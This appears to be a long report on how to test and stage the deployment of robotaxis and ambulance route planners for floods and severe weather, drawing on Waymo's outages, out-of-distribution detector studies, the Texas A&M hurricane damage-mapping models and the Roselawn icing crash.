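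A second comparison, between artificial and real rain, uses two of the study's results. The original camera network completed the course with artificial raindrops added to its live images, even when the effect was strongest. With real raindrops, it failed all three runs, after 35 to 61% of the route. The artificial test used a shorter section of the street on another day, so the drops may not explain the whole difference. But a developer who relied on the artificial result would have released a car that could not drive with rain on the windscreen.

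No published study appears to compare one driving system in simulated and real floodwater. Researchers could make a partial comparison with the *FRED* recordings by adding artificial water to the dry ones and checking whether detectors make the same mistakes there as on the real flood. The Japanese carmakers' guidelines contain an annex on checking virtual sensors against real ones, and developers could extend such checks to standing water by using a basin on a closed course.

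### Hazards that nobody thought of

Critics object that designers can only test what they can imagine, and that many of the worst failures come from things nobody listed. The search methods above don't fully answer this objection. ISO 34502 includes an annex on random testing within set limits, which is intended to uncover unknown scenarios, but people still have to set those limits. For example, a simulator that doesn't model drains will never produce a blocked drain, however many random storms it runs.

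The carmakers reply that physics limits how many ways a sensor or tyre can fail, so a list of failures based on physical principles can be complete even though the list of possible storms is endless. This is persuasive for a camera but less so for a route planner, which can fail for reasons that physics doesn't predict, such as a clerk entering a closure at the wrong address.

Another approach is to simulate a perception failure without specifying its cause. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* describes injecting perception faults directly into a test. Testers could make the car detect water only when it is 10 m away, as mud, glare or a broken wiper might cause it to do. If the car can't cope, any unlisted cause with the same effect is dangerous too. Testers still have to think of each effect, but there are far fewer effects than causes.

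Testers can also adapt a method ecologists use for counting animals to estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose two teams list hazards separately. One lists 30, the other lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 24/0.6 = 40 in total. Together the teams listed 36, so about four are missing. The estimate will be too low if the teams tend to miss the same hazards, so an ambulance crew and a group of software developers would make a better pair than two groups of developers.

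## Tests of detectors and weather limits that should stop a vehicle

No list of hazards is complete, so developers also add safeguards meant to stop a vehicle in conditions they never tested. Onboard detectors score how unusual the current input is compared with the development data, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Service rules require an operator to close an area or recall its fleet when a forecast, water gauge or official alert reaches a set level. A detector can react to a single flooded dip that was not forecast, while a service rule can keep vehicles from reaching the dip, but only if it is triggered early enough.

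Engineers call the detector's task out-of-distribution detection. Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters, which are part of the model they protect, and wrappers, which are separate programs around it. A filter needs less computing than a wrapper, but its performance depends on the model's, so a weakness in the model can disable the filter too.

### A detector that forecasts the past

A driverless car has to predict where the road users around it will go next. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, describe a wrapper for the models that do this. Such a model has an encoder, which condenses the last five seconds of a road user's movement and the surroundings into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns that list into likely paths for the next five seconds. Checking whether the prediction comes true would reveal an unfamiliar scene, but too late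 to help. The researchers therefore test the model on movements that have already happened:

1. Split the recorded five seconds, which contain 25 positions, into the first 12 and the last 13.
2. Stretch each part to 25 positions by filling in points between the recorded ones, to match the lengths the model was built for.
3. Run the first part through the unchanged encoder, and let a new decoder, trained only for this task, predict the second part.
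4. Calculate the loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability density that the new decoder gave to the road user's actual path.
5. Calculate the gradient of L with respect to h, the numbers that enter the new decoder's last layer. The score is the length of this gradient, S = ‖∂L/∂h‖.

The gradient measures how much the network would have to change h to fit what happened. Part of it comes from the predicted position and, for a bell-shaped prediction, equals the position error divided by the square of the spread. An error of 2 m contributes 0.5 if the decoder predicted a spread of 2 m, but 8 if it predicted a spread of 50 cm. The same error therefore raises the score much more when the predicted spread is small. The calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds, well within a 100-millisecond planning cycle.

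De Vita and colleagues tested the detector on Shifts, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. The unfamiliar scenes came from Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, two cities missing from the training data, and from drives in rain, sleet and snow. The detector reached an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. Using the loss itself as the score gave only about 51%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the gradient.

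### What an AUROC of 71% means

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of unusual scenes a detector catches against the share of ordinary scenes it wrongly flags at each threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unusual scene scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and a detector that separates the two groups perfectly gets 100%.

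A single AUROC can hide a complete failure in one kind of weather. De Vita and colleagues report one figure for the new cities, rain, sleet and snow combined. If three quarters of the unusual scenes came from new cities, a detector could score 78% on those and 50% on bad weather, which is no better than guessing, and still score 71% overall.

The AUROC also covers every possible threshold, while a car has to use one. If the scores of ordinary and unusual scenes form two bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 71%, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of unusual scenes would also flag about 81% of ordinary ones. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a target for false alarms at a stated detection rate instead. They argue that missing few cases matters more for safety than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

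Choosing a threshold is harder still if unfamiliar inputs can score lower than familiar ones. On another dataset, Argoverse, the researchers removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data and then tried to detect those movements. The AUROC was 70 to 79%, but the unfamiliar movements often had the lower scores. The researchers attribute this to poor training after removing so much data. A car that brakes only for high scores would have ignored many of these movements.

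None of these tests included a flood. The detector scores how road users move, so a line of cars turning around at the water might trigger it, but it might have no movement to score on an empty flooded street at night.

### When one road segment in a hundred is flooded

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when floods are rare. Suppose 1% of road segments are flooded, and a detector flags 95% of flooded segments and 5% of dry ones. (With the same bell curves, that would take an AUROC of about 99%.) Among 10,000 segments, 100 are flooded and 9,900 are dry. The detector flags 95 of the flooded segments and 495 of the dry ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

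95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

If the errors are independent, a car that drives 20 dry segments has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Stopping for each one would delay passengers, block traffic and risk rear-end crashes. Staff who see five false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss alarms.

Stopping can still be the right response. Over the 10,000 segments, obeying the detector prevents 95 drives into floodwater and causes 590 stops, so it is worthwhile if driving into a flood is more than about 6.2 times as harmful as stopping. A lower threshold that caught 99 floods but flagged 20% of dry segments would prevent four more drives into floodwater and cause 1,489 more stops. The change would be worthwhile only if driving into a flood were more than about 370 times as harmful as stopping. That might be true for a bus full of passengers near a fast river, but probably not for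 an empty car at a deep puddle.

Requiring a second alarm from another source, such as a road gauge, would help more than moving the threshold. If the second source were equally accurate and its errors were independent, 78% of alarms confirmed by both sources would be correct, but the number of missed floods would rise from five to about ten. Five camera frames of the same shadow don't count as five sources, because the shadow that caused a false alarm in one frame is still there in the next.

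### Unusual roads and dangerous roads

The base-rate example assumes a detector that recognises floods, but most out-of-distribution detectors only recognise unfamiliarity. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "familiar" as if it meant "safe". A system can handle many new situations well. The review's example is a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, whose detector may raise an alarm under a black ceiling although the colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions. A detector can also fail to raise an alarm when one is needed, because two things with very different meanings can share a texture or shape.

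| | Road is passable | Road is impassable |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | Dry street: the detector is rightly silent | Ordinary-looking puddle over a washed-out road: the detector may miss it |
| Looks strange | Street covered in fallen blossom: the detector may cause a needless stop | Fast brown water with cars floating in it: the detector rightly raises an alarm |

Testers should include all four cases and report the alarm rate for each, because almost any detector will score well on a test that contains only dry streets and obvious floods.

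A detector that flags unfamiliar scenes may stop flagging floods once developers add thousands of flood pictures to the development data and retrain it. The car then needs a separate estimate of whether a flooded road is passable.

De Vita and colleagues also used their detector to predict danger directly. They trained it on 10,000 simulated trips without a collision, then tested it on 1,000 safe trips and 1,000 that ended in a crash. At intersections it reached an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 67.9% for the next best method. However, almost anything unlike the training trips was also dangerous in this test, and half of the test trips ended in a crash, a far higher share than on real roads.

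### Whether a weather rule triggers in time

Waymo monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions, according to AccuWeather. Testers can replay records of past storms through a rule based on such inputs and check, for each storm, whether

t_flood − t_trigger ≥ t_decision + t_clearing.

The warning time, from the trigger until the first road floods, must be at least as long as the time staff take to decide plus the time the vehicles take to get clear. Suppose a rule triggers at 3 p.m., staff decide in five minutes and the cars need another 25 to drop off passengers and park on high ground. If the first underpass floods at 3.20, the rule triggered ten minutes too late. In Atlanta, the warning time was negative because a car got stuck before any official alert.

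Operators may badly underestimate how long they will take to decide to suspend service. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, requests to Waymo's remote staff rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5.55, according to its account to the state's utilities regulator (Waymo (2026)). It had begun recalling some cars at 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. If the invented fleet's operator also took 55 minutes to decide, it would need 80 minutes' warning.

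Forecasts can provide that much time. The Los Angeles Times reported that San Francisco's mayor announced Waymo's pause on a Sunday in November 2026 and that it began at 4 a.m. on Monday. Few passengers travel at that hour, so the fleet is easier to clear. Testers should count needless closures as well as storms in which the rule took effect too late.

The rule for reopening needs its own test. Waymo reopened in San Francisco after its Christmas Day closure while a flash flood watch still had more than a day to run, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. A watch is a lower level of alert than the warning that had prompted the closure. Reopening then may have been a sound decision, but a replay should continue until the water has gone down.

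### Stopping in time and in the right place

A safeguard can fail even if each part passes its own test. Suppose a car detects 95% of impassable water, stops before the edge in 95% of those cases, then chooses a safe place 90% of the time and gets help in time 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, the whole sequence works only 73% of the time. The new UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible, according to UN News (2026). But GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafts relied more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed pass/fail tests, so developers have to design much of the flood test themselves.

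Detection distance is the easiest part to measure. Braking from 40 mph on a wet road takes about 40 m, and a delay of half a second before the brakes act adds another 9 m. If the detector can recognise water only within 30 m, the car must already have slowed to about 30 mph to stop in time. De Vita and colleagues measured their simulated crash warnings one second before impact. At 40 mph, a car covers 18 m in that second, so even a perfect warning would come too late for the car to stop.

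The car also cannot wait for a person's advice before it brakes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a typical one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds to staff abroad. At 40 mph, the car travels a manageable 3 to 4 m or so during that delay, but it travels another 18 m for every second the staff member spends looking at the picture.

Where a vehicle stops can matter as much as whether it stops. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The police reported only a system malfunction. A commentary published a hundred days later,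 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that stopped them on the spot. Several vehicles behind them could not brake in time. A draft Chinese standard now requires the car's own system to respond sensibly when communications or remote help fail.

A storm can also cut communications, so testers should cut the car's connection as it approaches the water and see what it does. A good stopping place leaves a lane open, lets passengers get out and a recovery crew get in, and will stay dry if the water keeps rising. The Waymo that blocked a passable lane in San Francisco stopped in a place that met only some of these conditions. On many flooded streets no place will meet them all, so developers should decide beforehand which matter most. Keeping passengers out of rising water seems the obvious first priority.

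### When hundreds of vehicles need help at once

During the San Francisco power cut, requests for confirmation overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. This is the best-documented case of many robotaxis needing help at once. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

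SFCTA, the county transport authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This is probably a count of stops, because Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes by the 829 vehicles that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. Waymo emphasizes that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but that percentage doesn't reflect how long the cars stood there, since a two-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one. The county reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, and that Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. A fleet test should therefore record the length of every stop and who was waiting behind the car.

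The test should also include enough cars to overload the remote staff. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their cars request help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute. On average, 50 of the 70 agents are busy. If a storm hits a city with 800 of the cars and raises their rate to four requests an hour, 90 requests arrive every minute and the agents can answer only 70. After ten minutes, nearly 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes almost three minutes to reach an agent, which is long enough to count as a stoppage in California.

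Testing one car at a time cannot reveal whether cars will get in each other's way. A post from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis in the power cut were blocking other robotaxis, which means staff may have to move particular cars first.

Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there send fewer requests. A surge alert would be just as useful in a flood. Reducing requests would be riskier, because there is no standard safe response to murky water as there is to a dark traffic light. A car that stops requesting confirmation at the water's edge must either turn back or rely on its own estimate of the depth.

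Two time limits in California's new rules can serve as pass criteria. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They must also direct their fleets out of a closed area within two minutes of an official order, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company could meet the two-minute limit and still send its cars into water, so a flood drill should close an area where some exits are already impassable.

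The drill should also include dangerous instructions from remote staff. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore such instructions, but his office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this. On a closed course, testers can have a remote agent approve driving through water that is too deep for the car and check that the car refuses.

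## Field validation before deployment

A closed-course drill can show that a car refuses one dangerous instruction. Before anyone depends on a system, a city also has to find out how it works with local staff, streets and storms. The usual approach is to expand the system's authority in stages and withdraw some of it when something goes wrong.

The stages for the hypothetical ambulance planner might look like this. The numbers are judgements, and the city should settle them before the first stage begins.

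| Stage | What the planner does | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent operation | Records the routes it would choose, unseen by dispatchers | Three floods with no route over a road that gauges or crews found impassable | A route into impassable water, or a lost data feed that it didn't report: developers fix it and replay the storm |
| Supervised use through the flood season | Recommends routes, which a dispatcher approves or rejects | Five more floods with no dangerous recommendation, and arrivals no later than without the planner | A dangerous recommendation, even if the dispatcher stops it: back to silent operation |
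| Limited release | Sends routes straight to crews in a few districts, but returns to supervised use when a flood limit triggers | A year in which the limit triggered before the first road flooded in every storm | A crew meets floodwater before the limit triggers: back to supervised use |
| Wider release | Works in all districts, and in water up to the depth and speed that supervised use covered | Yearly review against new storms | A failure recurs after developers thought they had fixed it: back to supervised use |

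Five floods without a failure are weak evidence on their own. If each counts as one independent trial, the system could still fail in up to 45% of floods, by the same 95% standard as before. The stages mainly limit the harm from failures that earlier tests missed, so the city still needs withheld storms and simulated floods for the rest of its evidence.

### What silent operation cannot show

In silent operation, often called shadow mode, the planner receives live data while dispatchers work as usual. This is a safe way to find broken data feeds, slow calculations and routes over closed roads. It can't show whether ambulances would have arrived sooner.

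As with past ambulance records, the planner's route has a measured time only if the crew happened to drive it, so the data is complete only for calls where the planner would not have changed the route.

Suppose the dispatcher and the planner agree on 900 of 1,000 flood calls. Whether the planner is worth having depends on the other 100. Staff can often learn from a gauge, a camera or another vehicle whether the road it recommended was open, so they can catch many dangerous routes. They can only estimate how long the recommended routes would have taken.

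Each choice also affects later calls. If the planner's route would have brought a crew to hospital 20 minutes earlier, that crew could have taken the next patient, but in the record it is still on the road. If the planner would have sent every crew over the same bridge, the record does not include the queue that would have formed there.

Software that runs silently in a car, without controlling it, has the same problem over much shorter distances. If the human driver turns round 80 m from the water, the software never gets the closer view on which it would have based its decision. Testers also can't see how the driver behind would have reacted if the software had braked.

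### Supervised use when conditions are worst

Once dispatchers can see the planner's recommendations, the city can measure the benefit by turning the planner on for randomly chosen shifts and comparing response times with those on the other shifts. Randomizing whole shifts is better than randomizing single calls, because crews share roads and one call affects the next. Dispatchers should be free to reject any route, but the comparison has to include the calls on which they did so. Otherwise the hardest calls would be missing from the planner's results.

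Human supervision also removes some of the evidence. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California's utilities regulator, trained drivers may take over whenever they see fit and are more likely to do so in atypical traffic. This is sensible, but supervised driving therefore produces the least evidence in unusual conditions. Developers can recover some of the missing evidence by replaying each takeover in a simulator to see what the car would have done next.

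After 500 good route recommendations, a tired dispatcher may approve the next one without looking. The city can test for this in an exercise by including a few routes through deep water and counting how many the dispatchers reject.

### Sending a service back a stage

Waymo recently stepped back from driverless freeway service. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets and continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

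The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem, which is a better condition than a fixed number of days or miles. Similar incidents had happened on 18 May, and Waymo had already recalled its software over freeway construction zones. Thousands of trouble-free miles on ordinary freeways would be little evidence that a new fix works. For a car that drove into a flood, the equivalent condition would be safely handling a set of approaches to impassable water, including the one where it failed.

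### Waymo's winter method

Waymo described how it prepares for snow in October 2025, in *Creating an all-weather Driver*. The method has four steps:

1. Understand the conditions. Waymo treats snow as a range, from a light dusting to a whiteout, and separates falling snow from slush, ice and snow-covered roads. It had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.
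2. Design one system for many conditions. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when grip is low. Heating and cleaning equipment keeps the sensors clear, and cars share what they find with the rest of the fleet in the city.
3. Validate it by driving on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On closed courses, Waymo makes cars lose traction on ice. In simulation, it recreates rare events such as the 2025 snowfall in New Orleans.
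4. Expand the service gradually, with rules based on local conditions about when the cars may operate.

The combination is sensible because each kind of test covers gaps in the others. But Waymo gives no pass mark for any step, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would have stopped it from moving on. It also doesn't say how many of the snow miles the software drove. Even 30,000 miles without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000 miles. At that rate, 500 cars that each drove 100 miles on a snowy day could have five failures.

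### Denver's winter without much snow

Waymo came to Denver in September 2025, partly to test in cold weather. The city then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, according to Metzger in the Denver paper Westword. Waymo told a local television station that the weather would not delay the launch, because snowstorms in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast had provided the data it needed (Fish, 2026, *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*).

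This argument is partly right. A tyre slips on ice in Minneapolis much as it does in Denver, and the cyclone experiments found that a weather model can learn about strong storms from examples in other parts of the world. But local winter conditions also matter, and tests in Minneapolis can't show how Denver maintains or closes its roads in snow. In March 2026 Waymo released footage of snowy driving in six places and said it was learning how each city responds to snow, including road maintenance and closures. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company was also working on pick-up points blocked by snowbanks.

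Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo needed to collect "four seasons" of data. Waymo did so in Denver, at least by the calendar. It drove there through the winter with people behind the wheel, offered driverless rides to employees in the summer and admitted its first public riders in early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It would not have met a criterion based on the number of snowy days. A city should likewise measure flood testing by the number of storms rather than the number of months.

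In late November the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions, although its Denver service was already open. Opening a dry-weather service before finishing winter tests can be reasonable if the cars stop carrying passengers before snow covers the roads. Waymo does not appear to have published how often people had to take over in snow, how often cars got stuck, or a crash rate for snowy roads. The public evidence is mostly videos the company selected and descriptions of its methods.

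Detroit may offer a better test. Waymo began driving there without a person at the wheel in October 2026, at first giving rides only to employees. An analyst quoted in *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) expected the service to open to everyone early in 2027. If the employee stage lasts through the snow season, Waymo will have local winter results before the public rides in the cars.

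### Flood routing in Dallas and Iowa

Researchers have also built flood-routing tools with or for emergency services. SAFE-NET, led by Southern Methodist University and funded through the US standards agency NIST, suggests routes for fire engines and other emergency vehicles in Dallas. The tool combines travel time, crash risk and flood risk, according to NIST's *A Responder's Critical Path*. The team estimated flood risk from terrain, rainfall and reports of flooded places during two years of storms.

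Working with Dallas Fire-Rescue changed what the researchers built. Large vehicles struggle on narrow or winding roads, and left turns increase their risk of a crash, so a route from an ordinary navigation app may not suit them. The department also pointed out the danger of flooded roads. Such collaboration can correct a design before testing starts, but it isn't a field trial. NIST doesn't report response times, rejected routes or flood errors from live use.

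The closest public results come from flood models for Dallas by Safaei-Moghadam and colleagues, including Barbara Minsker, who also worked on SAFE-NET. It is unclear whether SAFE-NET uses one of these models. The models appear to raise many false alarms, and no one has tested how dispatchers would handle them.

Iowa's pilot is a web application for Cedar Rapids and Charles City. It shows which roads and bridges a flood would close, finds the shortest remaining routes to hospitals and other places, and suggests sites for emergency facilities. *Intelligent Transportation Network Decision Support with Real-time Routing and Data Analytics* (Demir, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) mentions "field testing" in the two cities in its executive summary. But the tests it describes apply the software to flood maps, such as those for 100-year and 500-year floods. It does not describe a crew or dispatcher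 using the application during a flood.

The map tests produced useful results, such as showing that Charles City's road network splits into separate parts in the 500-year flood. Demir and colleagues also list limits that would matter in an emergency. The river-stage maps depend on gauged rivers, and the software treats every road as two-way and doesn't yet include changing traffic. If a test only measured distance, a route that went the wrong way down a one-way street would pass as a short trip, but a crew would soon notice the error. Before a live trial, the team could replay the Cedar River flood of 2008 and compare the routes with the roads that were closed.

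### Drone images after hurricanes Debby and Helene

The best-documented field use was for mapping damage rather than planning routes. In 2024, researchers from Texas A&M University applied machine learning to drone images that a Florida State University team had taken after hurricanes Debby and Helene. One model labelled damage to buildings and another labelled damage to roads.

The building model had passed a fairly demanding test before the team used it in the hurricanes. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes how the team trained eight models on images from six disasters and tested them on four others. They scored the models by macro F1, which balances missed damage against false alarms and gives each damage class equal weight. The best model, which the team went on to deploy, scored 0.554, compared with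 0.175 for random guessing.

*Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes several later problems that the test had not shown. At Dekle Beach, Florida, the field team had a weak internet connection, so it shrank its images before sending them. Each pixel then covered 25.3 cm of ground, about twice as much as in the coarsest development images. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and did not pass them on. When they later ran the model on the full-size images, 82.6% of the buildings received a different label.

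The building outlines from existing maps also didn't line up with the images. Correcting them changed 39.1% of the labels at Dekle Beach. The earlier test had included misaligned outlines too, but they lowered the score only from 0.554 to 0.524. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since a label can change from one wrong answer to another. The percentages are consistent with 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the team corrected, so they also come from a small sample in one place. They still show that a test-set average can hide severe problems at a single site.

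Delays were also a problem, and they arose before and after the model ran. The model processed 415 buildings from the two hurricanes in about 18 minutes total, but the images typically took about a day to reach it. Emergency managers then had trouble with the map files because the one mapping specialist available during Debby was soon overloaded, so the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

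The team caught the bad labels from Dekle Beach because people checked every result before it went out. The team later trained 91 emergency workers, who asked only one question about how the model had been evaluated and were more interested in whether the results would fit their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season and 11 said "maybe". The deployments show that the system can be used in a disaster, but the team has not yet measured whether it improved any decisions.

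### How people used the road-damage labels

The road model is closer to navigation. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) had it classify roads as clear, partly affected or fully affected by flooding, debris or damage to the road itself. On withheld disasters, its intersection over union, measured by length of road, was 84% for clear roads, 16% for fully affected ones and 0.2% for partly affected ones.

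Emergency workers found the map useful early on, when they had little other information. They inspected reported damage immediately and largely ignored the "clear" labels. They accepted more errors if the map arrived sooner, and had no single accuracy threshold for calling the model good enough. They distrusted the results when the road lines didn't match the image.

An automatic route planner would take "clear" to mean that a vehicle can drive there, while the emergency workers took it to mean that they had no reason to look there. The hurricanes therefore provide some evidence for using this model to direct human attention, but none for connecting it directly to a route planner. If the output goes to a new user, human or automated, the system should return at least to silent operation, even if the model stays the same.

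### Aircraft icing and the Roselawn crash

An American Eagle ATR 72 met aviation's rules but then encountered worse weather than they covered. On 31 October 1994, it crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. It had been circling in freezing drizzle, whose drops stay liquid below 0°C and freeze when they hit an aircraft.

US rules at the time required manufacturers to show that an aircraft could fly safely in a specified range of icing conditions. Regulators had based that range largely on measurements from the 1940s. It covered typical drop sizes up to about 0.05 mm, but drops in freezing drizzle are commonly 0.1 to 0.5 mm. At Roselawn, a ridge of ice formed behind the inflatable strips that break ice off the front of the wing. The ridge disturbed the airflow, an aileron moved suddenly and the aircraft rolled out of control.

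Test pilots later flew an ATR 72 behind a tanker that sprayed water and found ice behind the strips. ATR enlarged the strips. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, published rules covering a wider set of icing conditions in November 2014. They took effect in January 2015, more than 20 years after the crash, and apply to certain new aircraft designs. Manufacturers can show that an aircraft is safe in all or part of the added conditions, or that it can detect them and leave safely.

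A similar rule for cars could specify water depth, flow speed and how quickly the flood develops. A manufacturer could then show either that its car can cross water up to a stated limit, or that it detects all standing water and gets away from it. The second option is harder for a car than for an aircraft, because an aircraft can usually climb, descend or turn, while the road behind a car may also be flooded.

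ATRs also had earlier control problems in icing, and US investigators criticised how the manufacturer and regulators had handled that information. The equivalent for robotaxis would be cars that entered floodwater and got out unaided. Such incidents should count as evidence for sending a system back a stage, even though nobody was hurt.

### What the rules require on weather

In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify their own products against federal safety standards, and no established standard tests whether an automated car can handle floodwater. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Since June 2021, an NHTSA order has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. If a car stalls in water without hitting anything, the incident may not meet the order's definition of a crash and may go unreported.

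Under rules in force since April 2018 and revised in 2026, California requires companies to have separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public use. According to Waymo's advice letter, its approved operational design domain covers "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. That wording would include a street flooded by rain.

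According to the letter, Waymo may also restrict its cars in certain weather, and a car is designed to reach a safe state if it meets conditions outside its current limits. This leaves flood limits largely to the company. A regulator could ask for a stated depth limit, or for proof that the car stops at water whose depth it can't judge.

The UN regulation approved in June 2026 doesn't set one weather limit for every vehicle. It would enter into force in early 2027 if it follows the timetable of an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which was adopted in June 2020 and entered into force in January 2021. The United States is not part of the UN approval system that applies the new regulation, so federal and state rules would still govern American robotaxis.

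The European Union limits small-series approvals for fully automated vehicles to 1,500 a year, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, which adds that no approval yet addresses winter conditions in Bavaria. Limiting the number of cars reduces the total harm a fault can cause, but it doesn't make any one car safer in snow.

In the EU, driverless cars fall mainly under vehicle-approval law, while emergency dispatch falls under the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to dispatch emergency services or prioritize calls. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use data suited to the place where the system will operate, arrange human oversight and make the system resilient to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings. These rules would probably cover a planner that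 decides which ambulance to send, but it is less clear whether they would cover one that only gives directions after a person has sent the crew.

These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and in 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed that date. The Act contains no flood test, so a provider would still have to decide which storms count as adequate evidence.

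### Waiting for a flood or releasing with restrictions

Waiting has a cost if a system works well in dry weather. Let B be the harm it would prevent on dry days in a year, H the extra harm it would cause in floods without restrictions, and c the share of that extra harm that the restrictions avoid. Releasing it with restrictions does more good than waiting a year if

B > (1 − c) × H.

Suppose the ambulance planner would save two lives a year on dry days but cause three deaths a year in floods. Full release would result in a net loss of one life a year. Restrictions that prevent 90% of the flood deaths would produce a net gain of 1.7 lives a year, and restrictions that prevent half would produce a gain of 0.5. For a robotaxi service with the same flood risk that saves only 0.1 lives a year, the restrictions would have to prevent about 97% of the flood deaths to break even.

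The city doesn't know H before it has seen the system in floods, but it can try a pessimistic value. It can estimate c by replaying past storms against its weather limits, as long as it includes sudden ones like the Atlanta downpour.

The sum also doesn't show who bears the risk. The dry-day benefits may go to the whole city, while the flood deaths occur in a few low-lying districts. Pan's results suggest that poorer communities could suffer more of the harm. A city could therefore require that no district be worse off. Unlike robotaxi passengers, who choose to get in, a patient waiting for an ambulance has no say in how the dispatcher plans the route.

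Another drawback of restrictions is that a system that never operates in floods never gains experience of them. The city can keep the planner running during storms but hide its recommendations from dispatchers until it has passed that stage. This also preserves some of the benefit if the planner proves better than people at finding open roads. Robotaxi companies can send out a few cars with trained drivers after the public service has stopped, but those drivers should stay out of water deeper than their vehicle's limit.

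Ordinary floods are common enough in many cities to test the data feeds, the staff and the weather limits within a season or two. Simulations and closed courses can cover deeper water. Waiting for a severe flood is impractical because the software would probably change many times before one arrived. If the season stays dry, the city can extend the restrictions without delaying the dry-weather service.

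An evacuation planner is a harder case because it offers no service in dry weather, so B is zero and a release that excludes floods is useless. Officials could run it beside their existing plans in drills and smaller floods, and have experienced staff approve its routes during a large one. Refusing to use it at all would also be risky if the existing plan relies on roads that are already under water.
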